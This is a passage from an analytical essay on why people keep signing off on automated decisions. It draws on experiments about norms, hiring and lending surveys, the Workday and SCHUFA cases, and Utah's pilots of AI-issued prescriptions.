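So how much people expect others to object to a machine's decision depends on the decision. They seem to accept a language model that turns down offers for its user, but have reservations about one that divides money. A bank's automated refusal partly resembles both roles, since the model turns down a request but also decides alone, and the applicant cannot respond by rejecting an offer. The games therefore give no clear prediction about loans.

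Niszczota and Antoniou measured what participants expected others to find appropriate, but not whether those expectations would influence participants' own choices, because participants never decided whether to delegate. No one approved the language model's split before it took effect, so the ratings compare a human decision with a fully automated one and do not show whether the user's approval would have removed the disapproval.

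### Measuring both kinds of expectation

A social norm depends on both empirical and normative expectations, but Bogard and Shu described only what others usually do, and the consulting story deliberately left out whether others approve. Neither experiment included an office where everyone uses AI but thinks it wrong, or one where nobody uses it but everyone thinks they should. Without such cases, researchers cannot distinguish a descriptive norm from a social norm.

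In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) measured empirical and normative expectations along with behavior. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen, which disappeared one per second. They could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost them $1.20. Breaking it harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

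Some participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others that a person had. About 64% obeyed in both groups. Participants also stated whether they would obey if various shares of other people did so, and if various shares disapproved of breaking the rule. The researchers paid some participants according to these answers. Their answers depended strongly on both what others did and what others disapproved of, and the pattern was similar whether ChatGPT or a person had chosen the rule.

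This is good evidence that people have conditional preferences even about a pointless rule and can report them. It is less useful for distinguishing the types of norm. Suri and colleagues asked about conduct and disapproval separately, so participants may have inferred one from the other.

People may also treat an AI much like a person when they see only the group's behaviour. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with a computer program and labelled the program as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, members decided how many of their 100 tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The label changed average contributions by less than five tokens, if at all, and the researchers found no sign that it changed what participants thought others did or approved of.

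Participants contributed more after rounds in which the group had contributed more, which suggests that they responded to what others did. But their response to the group's total was probably not strong, because their contributions differed little whether the program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing or copied the group's average. Mutzner and colleagues add that participants never saw what each member gave, which may explain why the label had so little effect. Individual conduct is much easier to see in a bank that records who approved each refusal.

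### From choosing an adviser to signing off

In most of these experiments, people choose between a human and a machine. A loan officer instead chooses whether to sign off on the machine's decision or let it take effect without her. Someone who prefers an algorithm's blood analysis to a doctor's might still want a doctor to approve the result. Similarly, an officer may trust the model more than her own judgement and still sign every refusal because her colleagues do.

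The regret findings suggest a possible reason for signing. A loan officer who let a refusal go out unread, and later learned that the applicant had deserved the loan, might regret it more if all her colleagues had read theirs. She might then sign to avoid that regret, and stop if skipping became normal. This conditional preference would depend on what others do, which makes it closer to a descriptive norm than to a social norm. No experiment has put participants in her position.

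Sign-off also differs in who can be blamed. In the consulting story, the employee could blame the analyst for the poor report. The loan officer is closer to the analyst, because others can blame her once she has approved a refusal. She might feel safer leaving the decision to the model, particularly if her colleagues did the same. But if the bank had made her responsible for every refusal in her queue, leaving one unread would not protect her.

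## What keeps a human signing off in hiring and lending?

Employers usually have a person choose whom they hire, but many let software reject applicants before anyone sees their applications. Lenders stopped requiring a person's approval for most credit card decisions decades ago, but kept it for many mortgages. Costs and legal exposure explain much of this pattern. The evidence for a social norm is weak in both fields, partly because most of it describes what organisations do rather than what signers expect of one another.

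### One job application

Suppose a 52-year-old accountant applies for a job with an employer that uses recruiting software from Workday, a large US supplier. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. It reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The application might go through these steps.

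| Step | What happens | Does a person approve the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The software rejects anyone who lacks a required licence | No, although a person chose the requirement |
| Score | The tool rates the accountant's match as "fair" | No |
| Shortlist | A recruiter opens the applications rated "strong" | Yes, for the ones she opens |
| Rejection | The employer emails everyone else in one batch | Only in the sense that someone pressed the button |
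| Offer | A manager interviews the shortlist and picks one person | Yes |

Employers can turn Workday's AI features on or off, so the steps vary from one employer to another. In this example a person approves the applicants who go forward, but nobody has read the accountant's application. If recruiters signed off because they thought they owed applicants a human review, they would have most reason to check the rejections. An employer that mainly wants to avoid a bad hire has more reason to check the people it hires.

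### How often software rejects first

MyPerfectResume's 2026 survey, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, found that 65% of employers said AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review. The company sells résumé tools. Of all employers, 26% said AI rejects up to a quarter of applicants this way, 25% said between a quarter and a half, 11% said between half and three quarters, and 3% said more. If the other 35% reject nobody this way, the average employer's software rejects between about 15% and 30% of applicants. The share of all applications rejected could be higher, because the employers that receive the most applications have the most reason to automate.

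Another survey asked nearly 1,400 full-time workers about companies rejecting candidates on an AI recommendation. Among companies using AI, 35% do this at any stage and 39% only at the initial stages, HR Dive reports. The remaining 26% never do, according to Human Resources Director's *AI could run hiring processes by end of 2026, poll suggests*. These figures don't show how many companies have dropped sign-off, because a recruiter may read the recommendation and the application before rejecting a candidate. In the same poll, 71% said companies always keep human oversight when they use AI for interviews, and 6% said AI runs the process alone.

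Applicants can rarely tell which of these happened to them. IT Brief UK reported on a UK survey in which 53% of jobseekers believed AI had rejected them without any human review, but the survey doesn't show how often employers actually did this.

Recruiters may not know much about other employers' practice either. For two years, most employers in an annual benchmark said they did not screen applicants with AI. When the organisers asked more specifically which kinds of AI employers used, 39% of those in North America said they used it to screen, match or rank applications, according to Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*. Some employers had probably adopted the tools since the earlier surveys, and others may not have thought of ranking as screening. A recruiter who relied on what other employers told her could therefore have overestimated how many still had a person read every application.

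### What US law asks of employers

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, a legal briefing by Cunningham and Witt (2026), covers the laws in New York City, Illinois and Connecticut. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares those in California and Colorado. None of these laws requires a person to approve a rejection before the employer sends it.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
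|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026; detailed rules postponed | No discriminatory effect; notice that the employer uses AI |
| California, privacy regulations | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to information, and in many cases an opt-out or a human appeal |
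| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; a court has put enforcement on hold | Notice, explanation of a rejection, human review on request |
| Connecticut, SB5 | Framework applies from 1 October 2027 | Written notice about the tool and its data |

Some of these laws still give employers a selfish reason to involve a person. Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (2024) describes as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making. Many employers argue that their tool doesn't entirely replace people and so falls outside the law, according to an auditor quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). That argument requires someone who officially makes the decision, even if that person reads little before making it.

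Employers have faced little threat of enforcement under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit under the law and by November 2024 had found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though the law does not necessarily apply to all the others. State auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city received very few complaints, but Cunningham and Witt point out that officials had not checked whether complaints were reaching the right department. The low number therefore may not mean that applicants accept the tools.

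California and Colorado reward a more thorough review. California's rules don't cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November that presume a candidate's score influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this by showing that the person who decided had enough time, expertise and authority, and independently reviewed substantial other information, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*.

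The Colorado rules give the example of a manager who sees the scores but also studies work samples and interviews every candidate. That manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot. The accepted evidence includes decisions that went against the tool, so an employer might be tempted to override it a few times just to have a record of doing so.

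A rejected applicant in Colorado can also ask for a person to review the decision without help from AI, within 45 days. This is an appeal, not sign-off. The rules were not yet final in early December, and a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after its ruling on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, requests at least twelve months after the final rules before any duty applies. If employers already believed they owed applicants real human review, the only new work would be proving that they do it. Staney doubts that many recruiting teams could prove it today.

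### Who decided in the Workday case?

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and says every employer rejected him. His lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, alleges that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

Workday argued that its software does not recommend or screen out anyone. The court replied that the claim covers participation in the decision, not only automatic rejection. An applicant can belong to the collective if Workday's AI rejected the application automatically, or if it scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and the employer received a result other than a recommendation to hire. At this stage, a recruiter's approval of a rejection does not take the applicant out of the case.

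In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective. Workday then asked the judge to break up the collective, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The judge will hear the motion on 9 March 2027.

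Workday therefore has a financial interest in the claim that recruiters make the decisions, whether or not they read the applications. Its website advertised that it could reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The court has not yet determined what happened in practice.

Sign-off is also hard to see from outside, as one of Workday's arguments shows. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday uses this to question whether its AI caused any harm. It also means applicants could not have told from the outcome whether a person had read their application, so they had little chance to reward employers that kept human sign-off or blame those that dropped it.

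### Whose opinion matters to recruiters?

Staney, who writes a newsletter for recruiters, keeps hearing the phrase "human in the loop" from heads of recruiting, who describe a process in which the tool ranks candidates and a recruiter decides. They may say this because they believe other employers expect it, which would be a normative expectation, or because it reassures lawyers and customers. One writer's conversations are not enough evidence to tell these reasons apart.

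Recruiters may get a different message from their managers. In 20 years in the industry, Staney cannot remember anyone asking recruiters to show how they reached a decision, only how fast they worked. A recruiter judged on speed might expect more disapproval for working slowly than for leaving an application unread.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about whose interests recruiters and bankers put first. The evidence comes from interviews with 13 volunteers who had taken part in a large experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted more guidance on when to override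 an AI's recommendation.

This makes the employer the most likely centre of a recruiter's reference network, ahead of applicants, although 13 volunteers are too few to establish it. The evidence also does not show whether recruiters follow their employer out of self-interest, obedience or a sense of what colleagues expect. The request for guidance matters too, because on Bicchieri's definition a norm requires people to know the rule and when it applies. Recruiters might share a rule that somebody has to approve each decision but have no shared rule about when to reject the machine's answer.

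### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Gaudeul and colleagues first had 528 other people act as applicants. In the hiring version, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending version, each applicant received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

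The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed or how much that applicant had repaid. About a third decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

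Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's grades.

The recommendations still affected participants' choices. Without AI, participants favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices in all three groups. They therefore did not reliably correct the generic AI's discrimination, and they sometimes overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred.

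These professionals were taking advice rather than signing off on decisions, and nobody told them what their colleagues did or approved of. The experiment casts doubt on one justification for sign-off, that a person will catch unfair decisions, but it does not measure why people keep signing off.

The results of *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters searching for candidates, are more favourable to human involvement. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, while the recommended candidates whom recruiters went on to consider scored 0.791 and those whom recruiters found by manual search scored 0.813. This would give an employer that wanted fairer shortlists a practical reason to keep a person involved. But these recruiters were choosing people to contact, not signing off on rejections.

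### A provisional diagnosis for hiring

The grades in the table refer to evidence that each explanation keeps people signing off, where they still do.

| Explanation | Evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Moderate | A person's involvement can keep a tool outside some laws, and employers check the people they hire more than those they reject |
| Legal duty | Weak in the US | None of the five laws requires approval before a rejection |
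| Custom | Weak | People chose applicants long before the software existed, but this fits every other explanation too |
| Moral rule | Weak | The interviewed professionals put the company before their own view of fairness |
| Descriptive norm | Weak | Surveys show what employers do, which may differ from what recruiters believe they do |
| Social norm | Weak | Heads of recruiting repeat "human in the loop", but their reasons are unclear |

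Self-interest is the main reason for human sign-off mostly among employers. A recruiter often has a selfish reason to approve rejections without reading the applications, especially if her manager counts how many she clears. If she reads them all anyway, the employer's legal exposure can explain this only if the employer checks her work.

### Two loan applications

Lending is easier to follow if we compare a credit card with a mortgage. The steps below are typical of the United States.

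| Step | Credit card | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The applicant fills in an online form | A loan officer helps to collect pay slips, tax returns and bank statements |
| Assessment | Software obtains a credit report and score and applies the lender's rules | An automated underwriting system returns a recommendation |
| Decision | The software approves or refuses, often within seconds | An underwriter checks the documents and the property's value, then approves or refuses |
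| After a refusal | The lender sends its reasons; the applicant may be able to phone and ask for another look | The lender sends its reasons |

For most cards, no person signs off on acceptances or refusals unless the application raises a problem such as suspected fraud. Personal loans have also become more automated. Upstart, a US online lending marketplace, reported in 2025 that about nine in ten of its loans were made without human involvement on its side. That figure covers only loans made, so it does not show how many refusals a person reviewed.

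Under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders report which automated system they used, what it recommended and why they refused an application, but they do not have to report whether a person reviewed the refusal.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans to many buyers with small deposits. It does not allow lenders to refuse an applicant solely because of the risk assessment from the FHA's scorecard. If the scorecard does not accept an applicant, an underwriter must assess the file. This human review is for applicants the software did not accept, whereas people in the hiring example mostly checked the acceptances.

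### How automated lending became ordinary

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company now called FICO in 1956 and began selling credit scorecards soon afterwards. A scorecard gives points for facts such as how long an applicant has had a job, and the lender refuses anyone whose total falls below a cutoff. The method suited card issuers because they handled large numbers of small, similar loans, and within a year or two they could see who had failed to pay and adjust the points.

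Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the act, distinguishes judgement by a person from a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Lenders may use an applicant's age in such a system, as long as it does not count against older people. The regulation treats a sound statistical model as a legitimate way to decide and does not require a person to confirm the result.

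In 1989 FICO introduced a general score based on credit bureau data, which even lenders without their own model could buy. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders, launched automated underwriting systems. A lender that wanted to sell them its loans had a reason to use their systems, whatever it thought of them. But it still needed someone to verify documents and judge whether the property was worth the price, so mortgage lending kept more people involved.

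### What lenders owe people they refuse

When a US lender refuses an application, it must send an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days of receiving the completed application. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the specific main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be acceptable if it was a real reason, but saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score would not.

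A model can generate a reason for refusing credit, so the duty to give one does not require human sign-off. The official commentary on Regulation B covers systems that automatically refuse applicants because of a single negative fact, and requires the lender to disclose that fact. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to name the credit bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision.

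State rules will add some human review. The California and Colorado rules also apply to lending, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, although California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks collect about customers. Banking groups were among those that pressed Colorado to revisit its draft in October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### The SCHUFA case

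In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice took a different view of credit bureaus. A German lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide the data behind the score and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

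Workday now makes much the same argument about employers. The Court rejected it in SCHUFA's case because the German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would lose protection, since SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to. The Court therefore treated the score itself as the automated decision.

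A lender that wants to avoid falling under Article 22 of the GDPR therefore has a reason to make officers weigh other evidence, and so to have fewer but more careful signers. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers request an explanation and a human review if a lender assesses them with automated processing. It doesn't require a person to approve every refusal in advance either.

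### Why was there so little resistance?

If lenders had followed a social norm of human approval, other lenders should have disapproved of the first card issuers to abandon it. Some lenders should also have kept paying people to sign off for as long as they believed that other lenders did so and thought it right. Instead, sign-off disappeared first where loans were small and numerous, and lasted where mistakes were expensive and someone had to check documents anyway, as we would expect if lenders were acting out of self-interest. A person refused a card by a machine could be just as unhappy about it as a person refused a mortgage.

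The test is weaker than it looks. A norm can apply to only one type of situation, so lenders might have thought they owed a person's attention to mortgage applicants but not to card applicants. Social norms can also collapse quietly once enough people stop following them. A historian would need to know what lenders expected of one another in the 1960s to tell a collapsed norm from one that never existed.

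The people most likely to object also had little influence. Loan officers who lost this work left the office, so they were no longer part of the group whose disapproval might have mattered. Online lenders started without any officers, so they had no practice to abandon. Some applicants had reason to welcome the change, because they could fare better under a scorecard that ignored sex or race than under a prejudiced officer.

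Americans still tell pollsters they oppose unsupervised AI decisions about loans, so low resistance does not mean approval either. But the people who went to court asked for things other than human sign-off. OQ wanted information and corrections, and Mobley alleges discrimination. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month had a right to an explanation. Litigants can only use the rights the law gives them, so these cases cannot show how much they would have valued a human signer.

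### A provisional diagnosis for lending

These grades again concern the places where people still sign off, which in the United States are mainly mortgages.

| Explanation | Evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Moderate | Sign-off survives where loans are large and files need checking |
| Legal duty | Strong for FHA refusals, weak for most other US loans | FHA policy requires an underwriter; adverse action rules require only reasons |
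| Custom | Weak | Underwriters approved mortgages before automated systems existed, but they also still do useful work |
| Moral rule | Weak | The bankers and recruiters interviewed in Italy and Germany put the company first |
| Descriptive norm | Weak | Lenders use common scores partly because loan buyers do, which concerns scores and not signers |
| Social norm | Weak | Lenders dropped sign-off in line with costs, with little sign that they disapproved of one another for it |

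The table explains why lenders have signers better than it explains what the signers do. A mortgage underwriter approves files because that is her job, whatever her colleagues think. Her employer has a harder time dictating how long she spends reviewing a refusal the software has already recommended. That may well depend on what the underwriters around her do and what they would think of her if she skipped the review.

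## What keeps a human signing off in medicine and government?

The law often gives the power to decide to individual doctors and public officials. A bank, by contrast, can replace its loan officers with software that refuses applications on the bank's authority. A clinic that let software prescribe would usually break the law, because only licensed people may prescribe, and a court might rule that a benefit cancelled by a ministry's software was never legally cancelled. Legal duty therefore explains more of the sign-off in these fields than in hiring or lending. It also makes other motives hard to identify, because we rarely see whether doctors would keep signing off if the law let them stop.

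### Where a clinician has to approve

US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). So if a clinic's software proposes renewing a patient's blood pressure drug, a clinician must authorise the renewal before the pharmacy can fill it. The table compares this general rule with California's law on health insurance and three recent developments in Utah.

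| Decision | Who must approve it beforehand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription in the US generally | A licensed clinician | In force |
| Refusal by a California health insurer to cover care as medically unnecessary | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | AI provisions in force since January 2025 |
| Renewal through Doctronic, an AI service in Utah | A physician at first, later nobody | Pilot since January 2026 |
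| First acne prescription through Nolla Derm, an app in Utah | A physician for the first 100 patients, then nobody | Pilot until 5 October 2027 |
| Clinical decisions by AI in Utah generally | A licensed provider, unless the state has approved an exception | Draft of 24 November 2026 |

*SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) allows only a licensed clinician competent in the medical issues to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity, though an insurer's other staff may approve one. The law therefore requires a clinician's sign-off where a mistake would deprive the patient of treatment. California reserved these denials for clinicians more than twenty years before it added provisions on AI, so the rule was not originally a response to automation.

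California's Department of Managed Health Care audits denial rates, and regulators can fine insurers that misuse AI or miss deadlines, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Insurers must decide standard requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Much like the loan officer, a clinician who reviews denials for an insurer has a queue to clear and an employer who answers to the regulator.

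A doctor who treats patients has more to lose personally. If she renews the wrong drug, the patient knows whom to blame, the medical board can discipline her, and her malpractice insurer may have to pay. Responsibility is much less clear when software renews the drug, according to researchers quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). It may be shared by the developer, the pharmacy, the state agency, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch, and a patient who accepted the terms of service.

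Health insurers can also keep a doctor involved by paying only for a doctor's work. Senator Bill Cassidy has drafted a bill that could change this by having Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah can temporarily waive state laws for companies that want to test new technology, and in January 2026 it did so for Doctronic. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first of its kind in the country. It covers about 190 medicines. To renew a prescription, a patient chooses a medicine she already takes, answers some questions and pays $4.

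Under the plan, Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then handles requests alone, involving a clinician only when its rules require one. About three months into the pilot, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, though the company expected to automate fully soon.

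The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests that Doctronic received from January through September, about a quarter. Some of those may still have needed a physician's approval, because the pilot's first phase required it. The pilot was still running in mid-November, when ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing its results for the state.

Physicians did find things to correct. In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with about 65 recommended renewals per 1,000 cases. Most of these disagreements may not have mattered much, since the state's AI office reported early in the pilot that the company had rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Later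 figures included 13 renewals with safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

Nolla Derm goes further by issuing first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physician review decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes alone and a physician reviews the results daily. In the last stage, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

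Both pilots use a physician's approval to test the software. If doctors owed each patient their attention, they would owe it to the 101st as much as to the first hundred. But the companies stand to gain from automation, so their plans are weak evidence of why ordinary doctors sign.

In spring 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). Eleven members signed a letter about the dangers of automatically renewing drugs that can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news.

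Doctors answer to this board of their peers, which can discipline them and has publicly opposed dropping sign-off. Loan officers have no equivalent. But the board's members could have signed its letter for different reasons. They may believe that doctors have a duty to approve each renewal, or they may simply expect the software to harm patients. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to health workers' economic fears.

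### How Utah would define a real review

Utah may soon make some of these rules permanent. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language for the state's 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, a licensed provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. AI systems that act without this review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

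Under the draft, review is not meaningful if a provider checks only a sample, checks after the patient has the result, or only confirms that a form is complete. Nor is it meaningful if the output takes effect by default unless she intervenes, or if an excessive workload, a rushed schedule or missing facts keep her from judging each case properly. This standard is stricter than ordinary sign-off, and the loan officer who approves two hundred refusals an hour would not meet it.

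The draft would also have courts presume that a doctor who acted on a wrong output had met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. If a system acted before any doctor reviewed its output, patients could sue whoever controlled the system for malpractice. A company could therefore have reason to keep doctors signing off to limit its own liability, even where the state allowed it to work without them.

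### What doctors think of colleagues who use AI

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested how clinicians judge a colleague who uses generative AI. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians from the Johns Hopkins health system each read one of three versions of a story in which a physician assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. The physician uses no AI in the first version, uses generative AI to verify a decision in the second, and uses it as the primary decision-making tool in the third.

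| What the physician did | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) | Healthcare experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| Verified a decision with AI | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Relied mainly on AI | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated the physician who relied mainly on AI more than two points lower for clinical skill. Using AI only for verification cut that penalty by a little over half. They also rated AI as slightly useful for making assessments accurate, at 4.30 out of 7, so the penalty was not simply due to a belief that AI was worthless.

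A doctor who expects such judgements has a reason to keep AI in a minor role, but it is less clear that she has a reason to sign off on its decisions. In the verification story, AI checks a decision the physician has made. Sign-off may be more like the version in which AI leads, because the machine produces the decision and the doctor approves it. If so, her colleagues might think less of her even though she signs. Yang and colleagues did not include a physician who let AI act without approval, so we can't tell how much signing would protect her reputation.

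The ratings also do not measure normative expectations. A clinician may think a colleague unskilled without thinking that he has neglected a duty, and the participants gave their own opinions, not their guesses about what other clinicians thought. If doctors underestimate how harshly colleagues judge AI use, the penalty will have little influence on what they do. A hospital could check for this by asking its doctors to guess the average rating.

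The sample may exaggerate the penalty. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to respond. All the clinicians worked in one health system, and attitudes may have softened since 2024 as more doctors have used the tools.

### Jurors and patients

Doctors also have to consider what a jury would think. In a 2025 experiment that Nonalgorithmic summarises, Bernstein and colleagues had 652 adults read about a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

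A radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has reason to accept the AI's warnings even when she doubts them, unless the jury would hear how often they are wrong. In a second experiment, published in 2026, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, but 53% did when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Self-interest could thus lead a doctor to read the scan independently first, then hesitate to disagree with the AI.

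Patients do not seem to regard a doctor's involvement as a complete remedy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, attributed to a physician, an AI or both. Participants found it less reliable and less empathetic if AI had supposedly been involved, even alongside a physician. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins likewise still objected to AI involvement when a person also took part.

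Patients' views matter more directly here than applicants' views do at a bank, because doctors see their patients and medical ethics requires them to put patients first. A doctor may therefore include patients in her reference network, but patients may have few chances to tell her what they expect. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used*, based on a survey conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, found that 53% of US adults felt they had little or no say over whether a healthcare provider used AI in their care. Another 16% thought they had some say, and 17% quite a bit or a great deal. Most (63%) wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had.

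Wanting a say in whether AI is used is different from wanting a human to sign off on its decisions. A patient could use her say to refuse AI altogether, or to accept an automatic prescription renewal because she can't take time off work to see a doctor.

### Which explanation fits medicine?

As before, the grades refer to evidence that each explanation keeps people signing off where they still do.

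| Explanation | Evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Moderate | Doctors face malpractice suits, and mock jurors favour those who read the scan themselves first |
| Legal duty | Strong | Only licensed people may prescribe, and Utah had to waive laws before its pilot could begin |
| Custom | Weak | Doctors prescribed long before AI, but the law required it for most of that time |
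| Moral rule | Weak to moderate | Utah's board objected on behalf of patients, though mainly because it expected harm |
| Descriptive norm | Weak | Studies of peer judgement do not measure what doctors believe their colleagues do |
| Social norm | Weak to moderate | Clinicians think less of a colleague who lets AI lead, but this is not yet an expectation about sign-off |

The evidence for a social norm is stronger in medicine than in hiring or lending because researchers have at least asked signers' peers for their opinion. A pilot like Utah's could improve that evidence if the state let ordinary clinics choose whether to keep requiring a doctor's approval. The law would no longer explain why some clinics kept the requirement, and researchers could ask the doctors there what they expected of one another.

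### Why an official's signature matters

A statute usually gives a power to an office-holder, such as a minister or the head of a department, who delegates it to officials. When an official signs a decision, she shows that somebody with the power has used it. Citizens and courts can also see from her signature whose reasoning they should examine.

The Australian tax office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of his debt. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Pintarich therefore could not hold the tax office to it.

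Legislatures can remove this legal obstacle to automated decisions. Australia's social security law lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. Finland's constitution makes civil servants responsible for the legality of their official acts, which seems to assume a human decision-maker. Yet Finland's Tax Administration and social insurance institution, Kela, already automate some decisions, according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*.

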